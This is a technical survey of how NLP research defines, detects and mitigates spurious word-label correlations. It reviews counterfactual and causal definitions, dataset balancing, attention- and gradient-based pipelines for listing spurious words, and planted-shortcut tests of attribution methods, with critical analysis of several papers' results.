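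More text about the same subject reduces σ, so a chance skew shrinks as a word becomes more frequent, while a skew from biased writing stays at 1/(2 − r). But larger datasets also add new rare words that are skewed by chance. The Bonferroni correction keeps nearly all of these words out of Gardner and colleagues' results. Training applies no such correction, so a model can lower its loss by using words skewed by chance as well as words skewed by biased writing.

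### When an informative word does not affect the label

The main rival definition asks what would happen if the word were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews. If replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction, something is wrong. They call a model f counterfactually invariant to a property Z of the text if

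f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same.

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways in which a property can correlate with a label although neither causes the other. First, the two may have a common cause. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also give more "helpful" votes, a positive tone will correlate with helpfulness. Second, the correlation may come from how the data were selected. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating in that dataset.

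Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, applied this idea to the correct label rather than the model's prediction, and compared it with Gardner and colleagues' condition in a toy language. Each sentence has a subject ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), a verb ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective. Half of all sentences are positive, and three numbers control the rest:

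- α is the strength of the link between food and sentiment. Pizza with a positive sentiment has probability (1 + α)/4, as does sushi with a negative one. The other two combinations have probability (1 − α)/4 each.
- β₊ is the share of positive sentences that say "was delicious". The others say "wasn't disappointing".
- β₋ is the share of negative sentences that say "was disappointing". The others say "wasn't delicious".

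The table gives the share of positive sentences among those that contain each word, for four settings.

| Setting | "pizza" | "wasn't" | "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.5, β₋ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| α = 0.6, β₊ = 0.5, β₋ = 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Does swapping the word change the label? | Never | Always | Always |

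How well a word predicts the label doesn't show whether replacing the word would change the label. In the second row, "pizza" is informative about the label, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the label. Eisenstein regards this as a classic spurious correlation. In the first row, no single word is informative, yet replacing "wasn't" with "was" always reverses the sentiment.

Only the first row meets Gardner and colleagues' condition, and only if people say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". A realistic grammar would need many more such coincidences to meet it. Eisenstein concludes that almost any real dataset will violate the condition, and that Gardner and colleagues blame too much of this on biased annotators. Writers who prefer plain statements to negated ones produce a skew in "delicious" without being biased in any ordinary sense.

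He also argues that some skews can do more harm than others. A model that relied on "pizza" would fail on reviews by people who dislike pizza, and such reviewers are much easier to imagine than ones who use "amazing" as an insult. How often people mention things varies between sources of text, while word meanings are fairly stable. He therefore recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but, on a plausible account of the task, do not affect it. A statistical test can find the candidates, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them affect the label.

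Fawkes and Evans (2023) later proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the data alone cannot show whether changing a word would change the label. Suppose a label is positive half the time whether or not a certain word is present. The label might be a coin toss unaffected by the word, or a coin toss that the word reverses, as "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of an adjective in Eisenstein's balanced language. The counts are identical, but changing the word never changes the label in the first case and always does in the second. Fawkes and Evans showed that no set of statistical independences limits how often the label would change.

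Eisenstein points out that his approach also has a gap. Negation was one of the first artifacts researchers found in NLI. In the toy language, however, "wasn't" and "delicious" have the same status under both definitions, because each can be informative and each affects the label. Anyone who thinks a model should associate sentiment with the adjective but not the negation needs a further argument.

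### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) addressed that gap in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* The sentence "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is still positive without the director's name. In their NLI example, the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow". If "not" is replaced with a blank, nobody can tell what the label should be. Researchers had called both words spurious, but a good model should ignore "Spielberg" and must read "not".

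Joshi and colleagues separate the two with a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the word and the label would lose the label if another fitting word took its place:

PN = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither the word nor the label would gain the label if someone put the word in:

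PS = p( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Here Y(X = x) is the label the text would have with the word in it, and both probabilities are averages over many contexts. Suppose, with invented figures, that annotators replace "not" in 100 contradictions and 80 of them stop being contradictions, so PN is 0.8. If adding "not" to 100 other pairs turns 30 of them into contradictions, PS is 0.3. For "Spielberg" and positive sentiment, PN and PS should both be close to zero.

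Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS. A spurious word with a low PN is irrelevant, and one with a high PN is necessary but not sufficient. Taken literally, the definition implies Gardner and colleagues' position, since some context can overrule almost any word. Joshi and colleagues admit this and suggest treating words with a high PS as genuine in practice. Measuring PS and PN also takes a lot of work, because people have to read and relabel the edited texts, although knowledge of the task is often enough to tell whether each is high or low.

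The distinction proved useful in their experiments, which compared an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of an MNLI hypothesis, with a necessary one, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For each feature, they made the labels equally common among texts with and without it, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", accuracy hardly depended on the group. For word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. "The whole week" entails "the entire week" because of what the words mean, but inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowing that northern Canada is cold.

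Joshi and colleagues also erased each feature from the network's internal vectors. Erasing overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group, while erasing "!!" made little difference. So correctly identifying a word as spurious does not show that the model would be better off without it.

Necessary features are also harder to test for, because changing one can change the correct label, and then the prediction should change too. HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap, instead keeps the overlap complete and varies the rest of the sentence. RoBERTa correctly labelled only 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailed pairs in MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

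### Balancing the words away

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues against trying to fix the training data by removing every word-label correlation, even if every such correlation is spurious. It argues that other spurious correlations would remain, and that going further to remove those would also remove information the model should learn.

Their first example is a training set of four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model can still get a perfect score by memorising the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If single words are spurious because context can reverse their meaning, then so are pairs. Serrano and colleagues later found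 this problem in real data. When they balanced the labels for single words in SNLI, two-word sequences became more strongly associated with labels.

Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can leave a model nothing to learn. Suppose the label is 1 when two symbols differ and 0 when they match. Neither symbol alone predicts the label, but the pair determines it, so balancing the pairs destroys the task. The same happens to any dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious patterns and keep enough of the others.

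Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing is desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. Such defaults are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand much less. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept, however, that one may want to remove defaults that are social stereotypes. They would rather train models on more examples of negation, sarcasm and the like, and allow them to abstain when a text is ambiguous. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and three interpretability methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They note that this single example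 doesn't show how common the problem is.

The case for balancing is empirical. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained the language model GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs, then used the z-test to discard those that contained features with high z-statistics. When they trained BERT on SNLI pairs and new pairs, both filtered, its accuracy on the "hard" test pairs rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. Keeping all the original pairs and adding filtered new ones avoided that loss, but the gain on hard pairs was smaller (81.8%). On HANS, the best version trained on MNLI data raised accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7%.

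These gains are real, but they don't show that balancing single words is enough, because the filter also covered word pairs, sentence length, overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model, and the new pairs made the training sets much larger. The gains were mostly smaller for larger models. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they deny that it can remove them all.

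Gardner and colleagues are cautious about another form of balancing, in which people make small edits to existing texts and relabel them. Suppose 60% of the original texts with a certain word are positive. If every edit keeps the word and reverses the label, 40% of the edited texts are positive, which is just as skewed. If only half the edits reverse the label, the share is 50%. The edits they examined fit this pattern. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the label changed a little less than half the time for a typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant skew. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts were about as skewed as the originals. Their proof that half is the right rate assumes that the edits affect each word independently. They consider this unrealistic for human editors, so they offer the rate as a guideline.

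### Which words a detection method should flag

The dispute did not produce an agreed definition. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers and found that only 12 defined spurious correlations in causal terms. The most common criterion was whether a correlation holds in new data (44% of papers), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it is harmful (28%), and whether a human would use it (18%). Some papers used more than one. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer wants from a model and is rarely a property of the data. Veitch and colleagues had made a similar point when they left it to each analyst to decide whether predicting sentiment from genre is acceptable.

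A detection method therefore has different targets under different definitions. The table compares them on three words that correlate with a label.

| A correlated word is spurious if... | "Spielberg" in film reviews | "amazing" in film reviews | "not" in NLI | What a method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is a single word | Flag | Flag | Flag | Labelled texts |
| changing it leaves the correct label alone | Flag | Keep | Keep | A causal account of the task |
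| it is rarely sufficient for the label | Flag as irrelevant | Depends on the threshold | Flag as necessary | Edited and relabelled texts, or knowledge of the task |
| the correlation fails in new data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Labelled texts from other sources |

The choice of definition also affects how researchers can score a method. Under the definition in the first row, any list of correlated words has a precision of 1, because "excellent" is as correct an answer as "spielberg". Precision can only separate good methods from bad ones under a narrower definition. Researchers who use precision mostly ask annotators something close to Wang and Culotta's question of whether the word determines the label, which is easy to answer for a director's name but much harder for "not".

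None of these definitions refers to a trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava later applied a z-test to a model's predictions instead of the labels. They take texts that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and test whether the model predicts the cue's label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

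## Asking the model which words it uses: the attribution pipelines of 2021 and 2022

Word counts describe only a model's training data. In 2021, two teams studied the models themselves by giving each word an attribution score and looking at the highest-scoring words. These lists mix genuine and spurious words, because a good sentiment classifier should rely on words like "excellent". One team compared the scores with word counts from the training data, and the other used a second dataset and synonyms to remove genuine words from the list.

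### Attribution scores and word counts together

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, measured how closely a word is tied to a label with local mutual information (LMI). This is PMI multiplied by the probability that the word and the label occur together:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) · log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

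The extra factor favours common words. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and has a PMI of 1.093, which gives a score of 2,588. The invented common word from the earlier PMI table, with 9,000 contradictions and a PMI of 0.300, scores 2,700, and a word seen only once scores 1.1. (Dividing all three by the size of the dataset would not change their order.) One-off misspellings therefore rank last without any smoothing. Du and colleagues took the top 5% of words for each label, which were typically stop words, negations, numbers and punctuation.

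To score words in the model, they used integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. It is a poor guide when the model is already certain, because small changes then have almost no effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over m steps along a straight line from a blank input x₀ (here all zeros) to the real input x:

IG(x) = (x − x₀) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f_y(x₀ + (k/m)(x − x₀)) / ∂x

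Here f_y is the probability of the correct label, and k runs from 1 to m. The team used 50 steps and reduced each word's vector to a single number, its length.

In 25.3% of MNLI training examples, the highest-scoring word was among the top 5% by LMI. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figure was 10.8%. Du and colleagues concluded that the models rely too much on such words, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Common words make up most of any text, so a word picked at random would often be in the top 5% too. In about 95% of MNLI contradictions and 96% of neutral pairs, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis, although premises are usually longer. This result is more informative, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the premise. The team computed gradients only for the classification head, and the vectors that reach the head already mix information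 from both sentences.

The comparison with LMI also fails to separate genuine words from spurious ones. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz applied it to five pretrained models on eight datasets. It marked more than half of the predictions as shortcuts for every model on every dataset, with a maximum of 97.4%. Their examples of shortcuts include "awesome" in "This is awesome!", so the comparison would mark a sentiment model's predictions as shortcuts even when the model works properly.

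Du and colleagues used the matches to decide which training examples should have softer labels, so they did not need a clean list of words. Softening the labels raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 58.0% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary test data.

### Scoring words by attention

Wang and colleagues wanted to list spurious words without needing the hand-labelled words that Wang and Culotta's method requires. They started with BERT's attention scores. In each layer, BERT recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the text. The attention scores are the weights, which add up to 1, and each layer computes several sets of them in parallel. The classifier uses only the vector of the special marker in front of the text, so Wang and colleagues took the marker's final-layer attention to each word and averaged it over the parallel sets.

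Let aᵢⱼ be the attention to word j in text i, and let p_pos and p_neg be the model's probabilities for the two labels. The signed score is

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · p_pos if the prediction is positive, and −aᵢⱼ · p_neg if it is negative.

Averaging over all occurrences of a word t gives ā_t. The word's importance is then

Î_t = log( ā_t / Σ ā ) − λ / log(1 + c_t),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and c_t is the number of times the word occurs. The last term penalises rare words, which can get a high average by accident. With λ = 6, the penalty is 8.7 for a word that occurs once, 2.5 for one that occurs ten times and 0.9 for one that occurs a thousand times.

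A word's score depends on the sign as much as on the attention. A word like "the" may get plenty of attention, but its scores largely cancel because it occurs in both positive and negative predictions. A word that occurs in nine positive predictions and one negative keeps most of its score. The method therefore still partly counts words, using the model's predictions instead of the correct labels.

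As printed, the formula can also score words for only one of the two labels. Words that occur mostly in positive predictions have positive averages and the others have negative ones, and after the division the logarithm is defined for only one of these groups. The seven top words that Wang and colleagues list for SST-2, such as "terrific" and "impeccable", all express praise.

The choice of λ also affects which words rank in the top 50. The lists at λ = 8 and λ = 10 overlap by 92%, but those at λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%, so 22 of the 50 words differ. Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, which seems to understate this difference.

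Attention to a word also may not measure how much the model relies on it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, point out that final-layer vectors already contain information from neighbouring words, so attention to the position of "Spielberg" may reflect the phrase around it. When Wang and colleagues replaced attention with integrated gradients, the precision of their lists changed by at most ten percentage points. But two methods can produce similar lists without either being a good measure of reliance. Bastings and colleagues tested integrated gradients, though not attention, by fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 data in which a planted token determined the label. After checking that the model had learned the rule, they found that integrated gradients with an all-zero starting point ranked the token first in only 29% of texts. The length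 of the plain gradient, a simpler score, did so in 99%.

### Subtracting importance on a second dataset

To remove words like "terrific", Wang and colleagues ran the same model on a second dataset for the same task. They rescaled the importance scores on each dataset to run from 0 to 1,

Ĩ_t = (Î_t − min Î) / (max Î − min Î),

and ranked words by the difference between the first dataset, A, and the second, B:

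difference = Ĩ_t(A) − Ĩ_t(B)

For a model trained on SST-2, the second dataset was Yelp, which contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses. "Good" should be important in both kinds of review, so the difference in its importance is near zero and the method discards it. "Spielberg" may be important in film reviews but hardly in restaurant reviews, so the method keeps it. For a model trained on Amazon reviews of kitchen products, the second dataset was reviews of electronics.

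Chew and colleagues object that suitable extra datasets can be expensive to collect. But the second set of texts doesn't need labels, because the scores depend only on the model's predictions.

A more serious problem is that the method fails when the second dataset shares the spurious correlation. If a word misleads the model in the same way on both datasets, its two scores cancel and the method treats it as genuine. "Definitely" may be such a word. It expresses emphasis, not approval, yet Wang and colleagues list it among the most important words for both the Yelp and the kitchen reviews. Štefánik and colleagues found in question answering that datasets from different sources can still share a spurious correlation.

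Choosing a very different dataset reduces this risk, but a word that is common in one dataset and rare in the other can then show a large difference in score, even if the model relies on it equally in both. "Ambitious" is a genuine word in film reviews and "delicious" in restaurant reviews, but each is rare in the other kind of review, where the penalty for rare words lowers its score. The subtraction therefore partly measures what the reviews are about. For kitchen products, the words that annotators later confirmed as spurious were largely product and brand names, including "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

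### Swapping the word for a synonym

The last step is meant to remove genuine words that belong to a single domain. Wang and colleagues collected synonyms for each remaining candidate from word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together, from the dictionary database WordNet, and from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They replaced the candidate with its synonyms in every sentence that contained it and compared the model's accuracy before and after. If the difference was smaller than a threshold δ, they dropped the word from the list.

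The reasoning is that a model responding to a word's meaning should treat a synonym the same way. In one review, about a container that failed to keep bread fresh, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. In another, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" flipped it from positive to negative.

In an example with invented numbers, "performances" occurs in ten film reviews, of which the model classifies nine as positive and one as negative. Attention times probability averages 0.19 in the positive reviews and is 0.09 in the negative one, so the signed average is (9 × 0.19 − 0.09)/10 = 0.162. Dividing this by 50, the assumed sum of the averages for all words, and taking the logarithm gives −5.73. The penalty of 2.50 (with λ = 6) lowers the importance to −8.23, which becomes 0.78 when the range from −20 to −5 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table compares "performances"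 with two genuine words, assuming a threshold of five percentage points.

| Word (all figures invented) | Importance, film reviews | Importance, restaurant reviews | Difference | Accuracy before and after swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Not tested | Dropped after the subtraction |
| "ambitious" | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 92%, 90% | Dropped after the swap |
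| "performances" | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 92%, 80% | Kept as spurious |

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a shortcut for one word and not for its synonym. When Chew and colleagues made every training review containing "movie" negative, fine-tuning changed how RoBERTa represented "movie" but hardly affected "film".

The test works only if the replacements keep the meaning, and often they may not. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, studied programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. One takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word. Of the 26,600 swaps it made in news texts, 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used one for the wrong sense. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it" would be a wrong-sense swap.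 Because such programs look for swaps that fool a classifier, these figures probably exaggerate how often an ordinary WordNet synonym is wrong.

Chiang and Lee also examined the same kind of word vectors that Wang and colleagues used. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, they found on average 0.22 synonyms of the right sense, 1.01 of the wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. Most of the rest were unrelated words. Wang and colleagues accepted only neighbours above a minimum similarity, which should exclude most unrelated words. But similarity did not separate right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones well (a score of 0.63, where chance is 0.5). A bad replacement that changes a sentence's meaning can lower accuracy even if the model handled the original word correctly, which makes a genuine word look spurious.

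The opposite error occurs when a word and its synonym share a bias. In Jigsaw's toxicity data, "gay" and "homosexual" were both overrepresented in toxic comments. A model that treats both as signs of toxicity would lose little accuracy when one replaces the other, so the test would wrongly judge "gay" to be genuine and discard it. The test misses reliance on an irrelevant meaning that several words share because it detects only reliance on a particular word.

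Names are also a difficulty, because "Spielberg" has no synonyms. A better rule would be to choose replacements that keep the correct label, as in the Adam Sandler and Hugh Grant example from Veitch and colleagues. For a name, the replacement could be another name of the same kind. Swapping "iPod" for "iPhone" is informative even though they are different products, because the swap should not change whether the reviewer was satisfied.

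The change in accuracy can also understate how many predictions depend on a word. If swapping the word in 100 sentences turns 12 correct predictions into errors and 8 errors into correct predictions, 20 predictions have changed, but accuracy falls by only four percentage points.

### How people judged the lists

Wang and colleagues had no list of which words in the sentiment datasets were truly spurious, so they hired three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge each word. The workers answered yes or no to whether the word determined the sentiment in most of the sample sentences. An early version of the task also offered "unsure", but most workers never chose it.

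The intraclass correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the annotators agree perfectly and a value near 0 means their answers differ as much on the same word as on different words. The team also checked whether five sample sentences per word were enough. On a batch of 25 words, workers who saw every sentence containing the word agreed 84% of the time with workers who saw only five.

The agreement is good for such a vague question, though some of the results are debatable. The words that workers confirmed as spurious for SST-2 include "recycled", which is a criticism when it describes a plot. The question also makes it easy for the pipeline to score well, because a "no" means only that the word doesn't determine the sentiment, which is true of most nouns. Workers did not have to judge whether the word correlated with the label or affected the model. Precision by this standard rose with each step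 of the pipeline, but the confirmed words were not always the ones that affected the model most.

### Surgeons and physicians

One test with a known answer used a dataset of short biographies that Pruthi and colleagues had built, in which the task is to tell surgeons from other physicians. More than 80% of the surgeons in the source data were men. To strengthen the link with gender, the team kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians, which multiplies the odds ratio between gender and profession by 100. Their BERT model's accuracy was 97.2% with the gender words in the biographies and 95.0% without them.

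Wang and colleagues checked whether their method would find 12 known gender words, such as "she", "his" and "mr." Six of its top ten words were among these: "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his". The other four were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". Nine of the 12 were in the top 50.

This is far better than chance, since a vocabulary contains thousands of words. The score may even be too strict, because "practices" could be a spurious word that nobody had put on the list. But the test was easy, because the correlation was artificially strong and the words were very common. The result also probably reflects mainly the attention scores, not the later steps of the pipeline, since Wang and colleagues name no second dataset for this task and "she" has no synonym to swap in.

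### What masking the words achieved

If the words on a list mislead a model, hiding them should improve its accuracy on new data. Wang and colleagues hid the words that annotators had confirmed in the training texts (followed by retraining), in the test texts, or in both. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment models on reviews from a different source.

| Trained on, tested on | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
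|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Kitchen | 87.43% | 87.50% | 87.72% | 87.76% |
| SST-2, Electronics | 84.30% | 83.96% | 84.13% | 83.74% |
| Kitchen, SST-2 | 71.45% | 71.56% | 72.82% | 72.82% |
| Kitchen, Electronics | 98.22% | 98.07% | 98.60% | 98.62% |
| Electronics, SST-2 | 73.05% | 72.94% | 74.08% | 74.08% |
| Electronics, Kitchen | 98.79% | 98.77% | 98.79% | 98.80% |

Masking in the training texts mostly helped, but only a little. Masking only in the test texts lowered accuracy in four of the six cases, and every version of masking lowered accuracy on the transfer from SST-2 to electronics. The largest gain, from 71.45% to 72.82%, could easily be chance. All the SST-2 figures in the table fit a test set of 872 sentences, the size of the standard development set, and on that set the gain is 12 more sentences classified correctly.

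Wang and colleagues also looked at kitchen reviews that contained a confirmed word and that the original model had misclassified. Masking the words in training corrected about 24% of these errors. (The paper prints 0.24 beside percentages, but only 24% fits its other results.) Accuracy on all kitchen reviews containing a confirmed word stayed at 99.15%, so the retrained model must have made about as many new errors as it corrected. Retraining alone can shift errors in this way, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with models trained with randomly chosen words masked, so their results don't show how much of the change came from the spurious words.

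The results for surgeons and physicians look more dramatic at first.

| Gender words masked in | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Gap (percentage points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No texts | 94.02% | 99.50% | 5.48 | 97.46% |
| Test texts only | 92.28% | 96.36% | 4.08 | 94.84% |
| Training texts only | 93.26% | 92.40% | 0.86 | 92.66% |
| Both | 94.46% | 99.06% | 4.60 | 97.34% |

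Masking in the training texts shrank the gap from 5.48 points to 0.86, which Wang and colleagues present as a gain in fairness. But the gap shrank because accuracy on women fell by 7.1 points, and accuracy on men did not improve. One likely reason for the drop is that the test texts contained words that were absent from the fine-tuning texts.

Masking the words in both sets of texts left accuracy and the gap close to their original values. The model could evidently do well without them. It may have used medical vocabulary, or hints of gender that the masking left in place.

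The accuracy gap between men and women is a poor measure of the harm. In Pruthi and colleagues' sample of biographies, most of the women are physicians, so a model can score very well on women while misclassifying many of the female surgeons. A gender shortcut would hurt female surgeons and male physicians, but Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy for either group.

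## The trade-off between finding spurious words and finding influential ones

Wang and colleagues reported both precision and the average importance to the model of the words that annotators confirmed as spurious. The table gives both figures for the top 50 words after each step of their method: ranking by attention, subtracting importance on a second dataset, and swapping in synonyms.

| Dataset | Measure | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
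|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Precision | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | Importance | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Yelp | Precision | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Yelp | Importance | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amazon Kitchen | Precision | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Kitchen | Importance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For SST-2 and Yelp, precision rises with each step while importance falls. Annotators confirmed one of the 50 SST-2 words after the first step and 16 after the third, but the average importance of the confirmed words fell from 0.96 to 0.85.

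This happens because genuine words such as "terrific" fill the top of the first list, which contains the 50 words with the highest importance. The later filtering steps remove many of these and replace them with words ranked below the top 50. The more genuine words they remove, the further down the ranking the replacements come from.

### Why the table is weak evidence

The importance score is based on attention, and Wang and colleagues did not check it by removing the words and seeing how many predictions changed. It also includes a penalty for rare words, which could explain the whole fall in the score for SST-2. If the scores ran from −20 to −5 before rescaling (an invented range, since the paper gives none), a fall of 0.11 would be 1.65 units on a logarithmic scale. This could mean that the confirmed words received a fifth as much attention. With λ = 6, it could equally mean that they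 received the same attention but occurred ten times each instead of a thousand.

The SST-2 average after step 1 is based on a single word. Annotators confirmed one word in the top 20 and one in the top 50, which must be the same word, yet the paper gives its importance as 0.97 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The same inconsistency occurs in two other places. An average over all the listed words, confirmed or not, would produce this pattern, because longer lists include lower scores. The fall in average importance from step 1 to later steps would then follow from the procedure alone, since no other list of 50 words can have a higher average than the one from step 1. However, the paper seems to describe an average over confirmed words only, so there may be an error in the calculation or the table.

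A lower average is also compatible with a method that kept every influential spurious word and added less influential ones. For Yelp, annotators confirmed nine words after step 1, with an average of 0.95, and 28 after step 3, with an average of 0.87. If all nine were still on the final list, the other 19 would average 0.83.

The annotators may also have counted some of the most influential spurious words as genuine. The ten most important Yelp words, going by the order in which the paper lists them, include "Definitely", "is" and "Very", but annotators confirmed only one of the ten as spurious. They must therefore have decided that at least two of these three words determine the sentiment.

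The kitchen reviews show no trade-off. The model's highest-scoring words already included many product and brand names, so the filters had few genuine words to remove. Precision reached 1.00 while importance stayed at 0.95. The two goals seem to conflict more when the model ranks more genuine words above the spurious ones.

### Auditing data and repairing a model

Someone auditing a dataset wants to know which words could mislead any model trained on it. How much one model relies on a word matters less, because another model may rely on different words. The auditor should therefore prefer the list with the higher precision. At the rate of the first SST-2 list, finding 16 spurious words would mean reading 800 candidates instead of 50. The auditor may still want to check the important words that the second step removed, because that step also removes shortcuts that work in both datasets.

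Someone repairing a model needs to find the words that change the most predictions, and average attention predicts that number poorly even if attention measures reliance. Suppose one spurious word occurs in 500 of 10,000 reviews, and removing it changes 4% of their predictions, or 20. Another occurs in 20 reviews, and removing it changes half of their predictions, or 10. The second word has more influence each time it occurs, but the first changes twice as many predictions. Someone repairing the model can sensibly have people confirm which candidates are spurious, test the effect of removing each confirmed word from the texts that contain it, and start repairs with the words that change the most predictions.

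### Planted shortcuts as a test

Both uses depend on whether attribution scores measure how much a model relies on a word. Bastings and colleagues designed their planted shortcuts to test this. They used SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with examples made by inserting artificial tokens at random positions in real texts and setting the label according to a rule.

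In the simplest of the three kinds of rule, one token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The second and third imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone is weak evidence of the label.

The fine-tuned BERT models were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts whose labels followed the rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the fine-tuned models could not have predicted the labels from anything else in the texts.

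The main measure was precision at k, here calculated for each text separately:

p@k = (1/N) Σ (planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens of text i) / k

N is the number of texts, and k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, either one or two. If the shortcut has two tokens, a method that always finds one and misses the other scores 0.5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking you have to go to find all the planted tokens.

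The table covers BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. The ranges span nine tests, three rules on each of three datasets.

| Attribution score | BERT, one token in SST-2 | BERT, all nine tests | LSTM, all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
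| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from mask or unknown-word tokens | 0.71 | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The gradient's length was the best score for BERT, at 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine tests. The lowest was 0.87, on the long IMDB reviews. Averaging the gradient's components worked much worse, probably because positive and negative components cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has an average of zero but a length of 4.2. But the length is never negative, so it does not show which label a token supports.

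Integrated gradients was sensitive to small changes in its settings. Starting from mask tokens instead of zeros raised its precision on the simplest SST-2 test from 0.29 to 0.71, but computing the gradients from the model's probabilities instead of its raw outputs lowered that to 0.48. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, runs the model on each variant and fits a simple linear model to the results. It was nearly perfect for single tokens but fell to 0.59 on toxicity comments where the shortcut needed a second token.

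No score was reliable for every model. Gradient times input found every planted token in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. The gradient's length found only about half the tokens of two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. On one ordinary SST-2 sentence, the gradient's length ranked the name "Eastwood" as the most important token, while LIME and gradient times input ranked it last.

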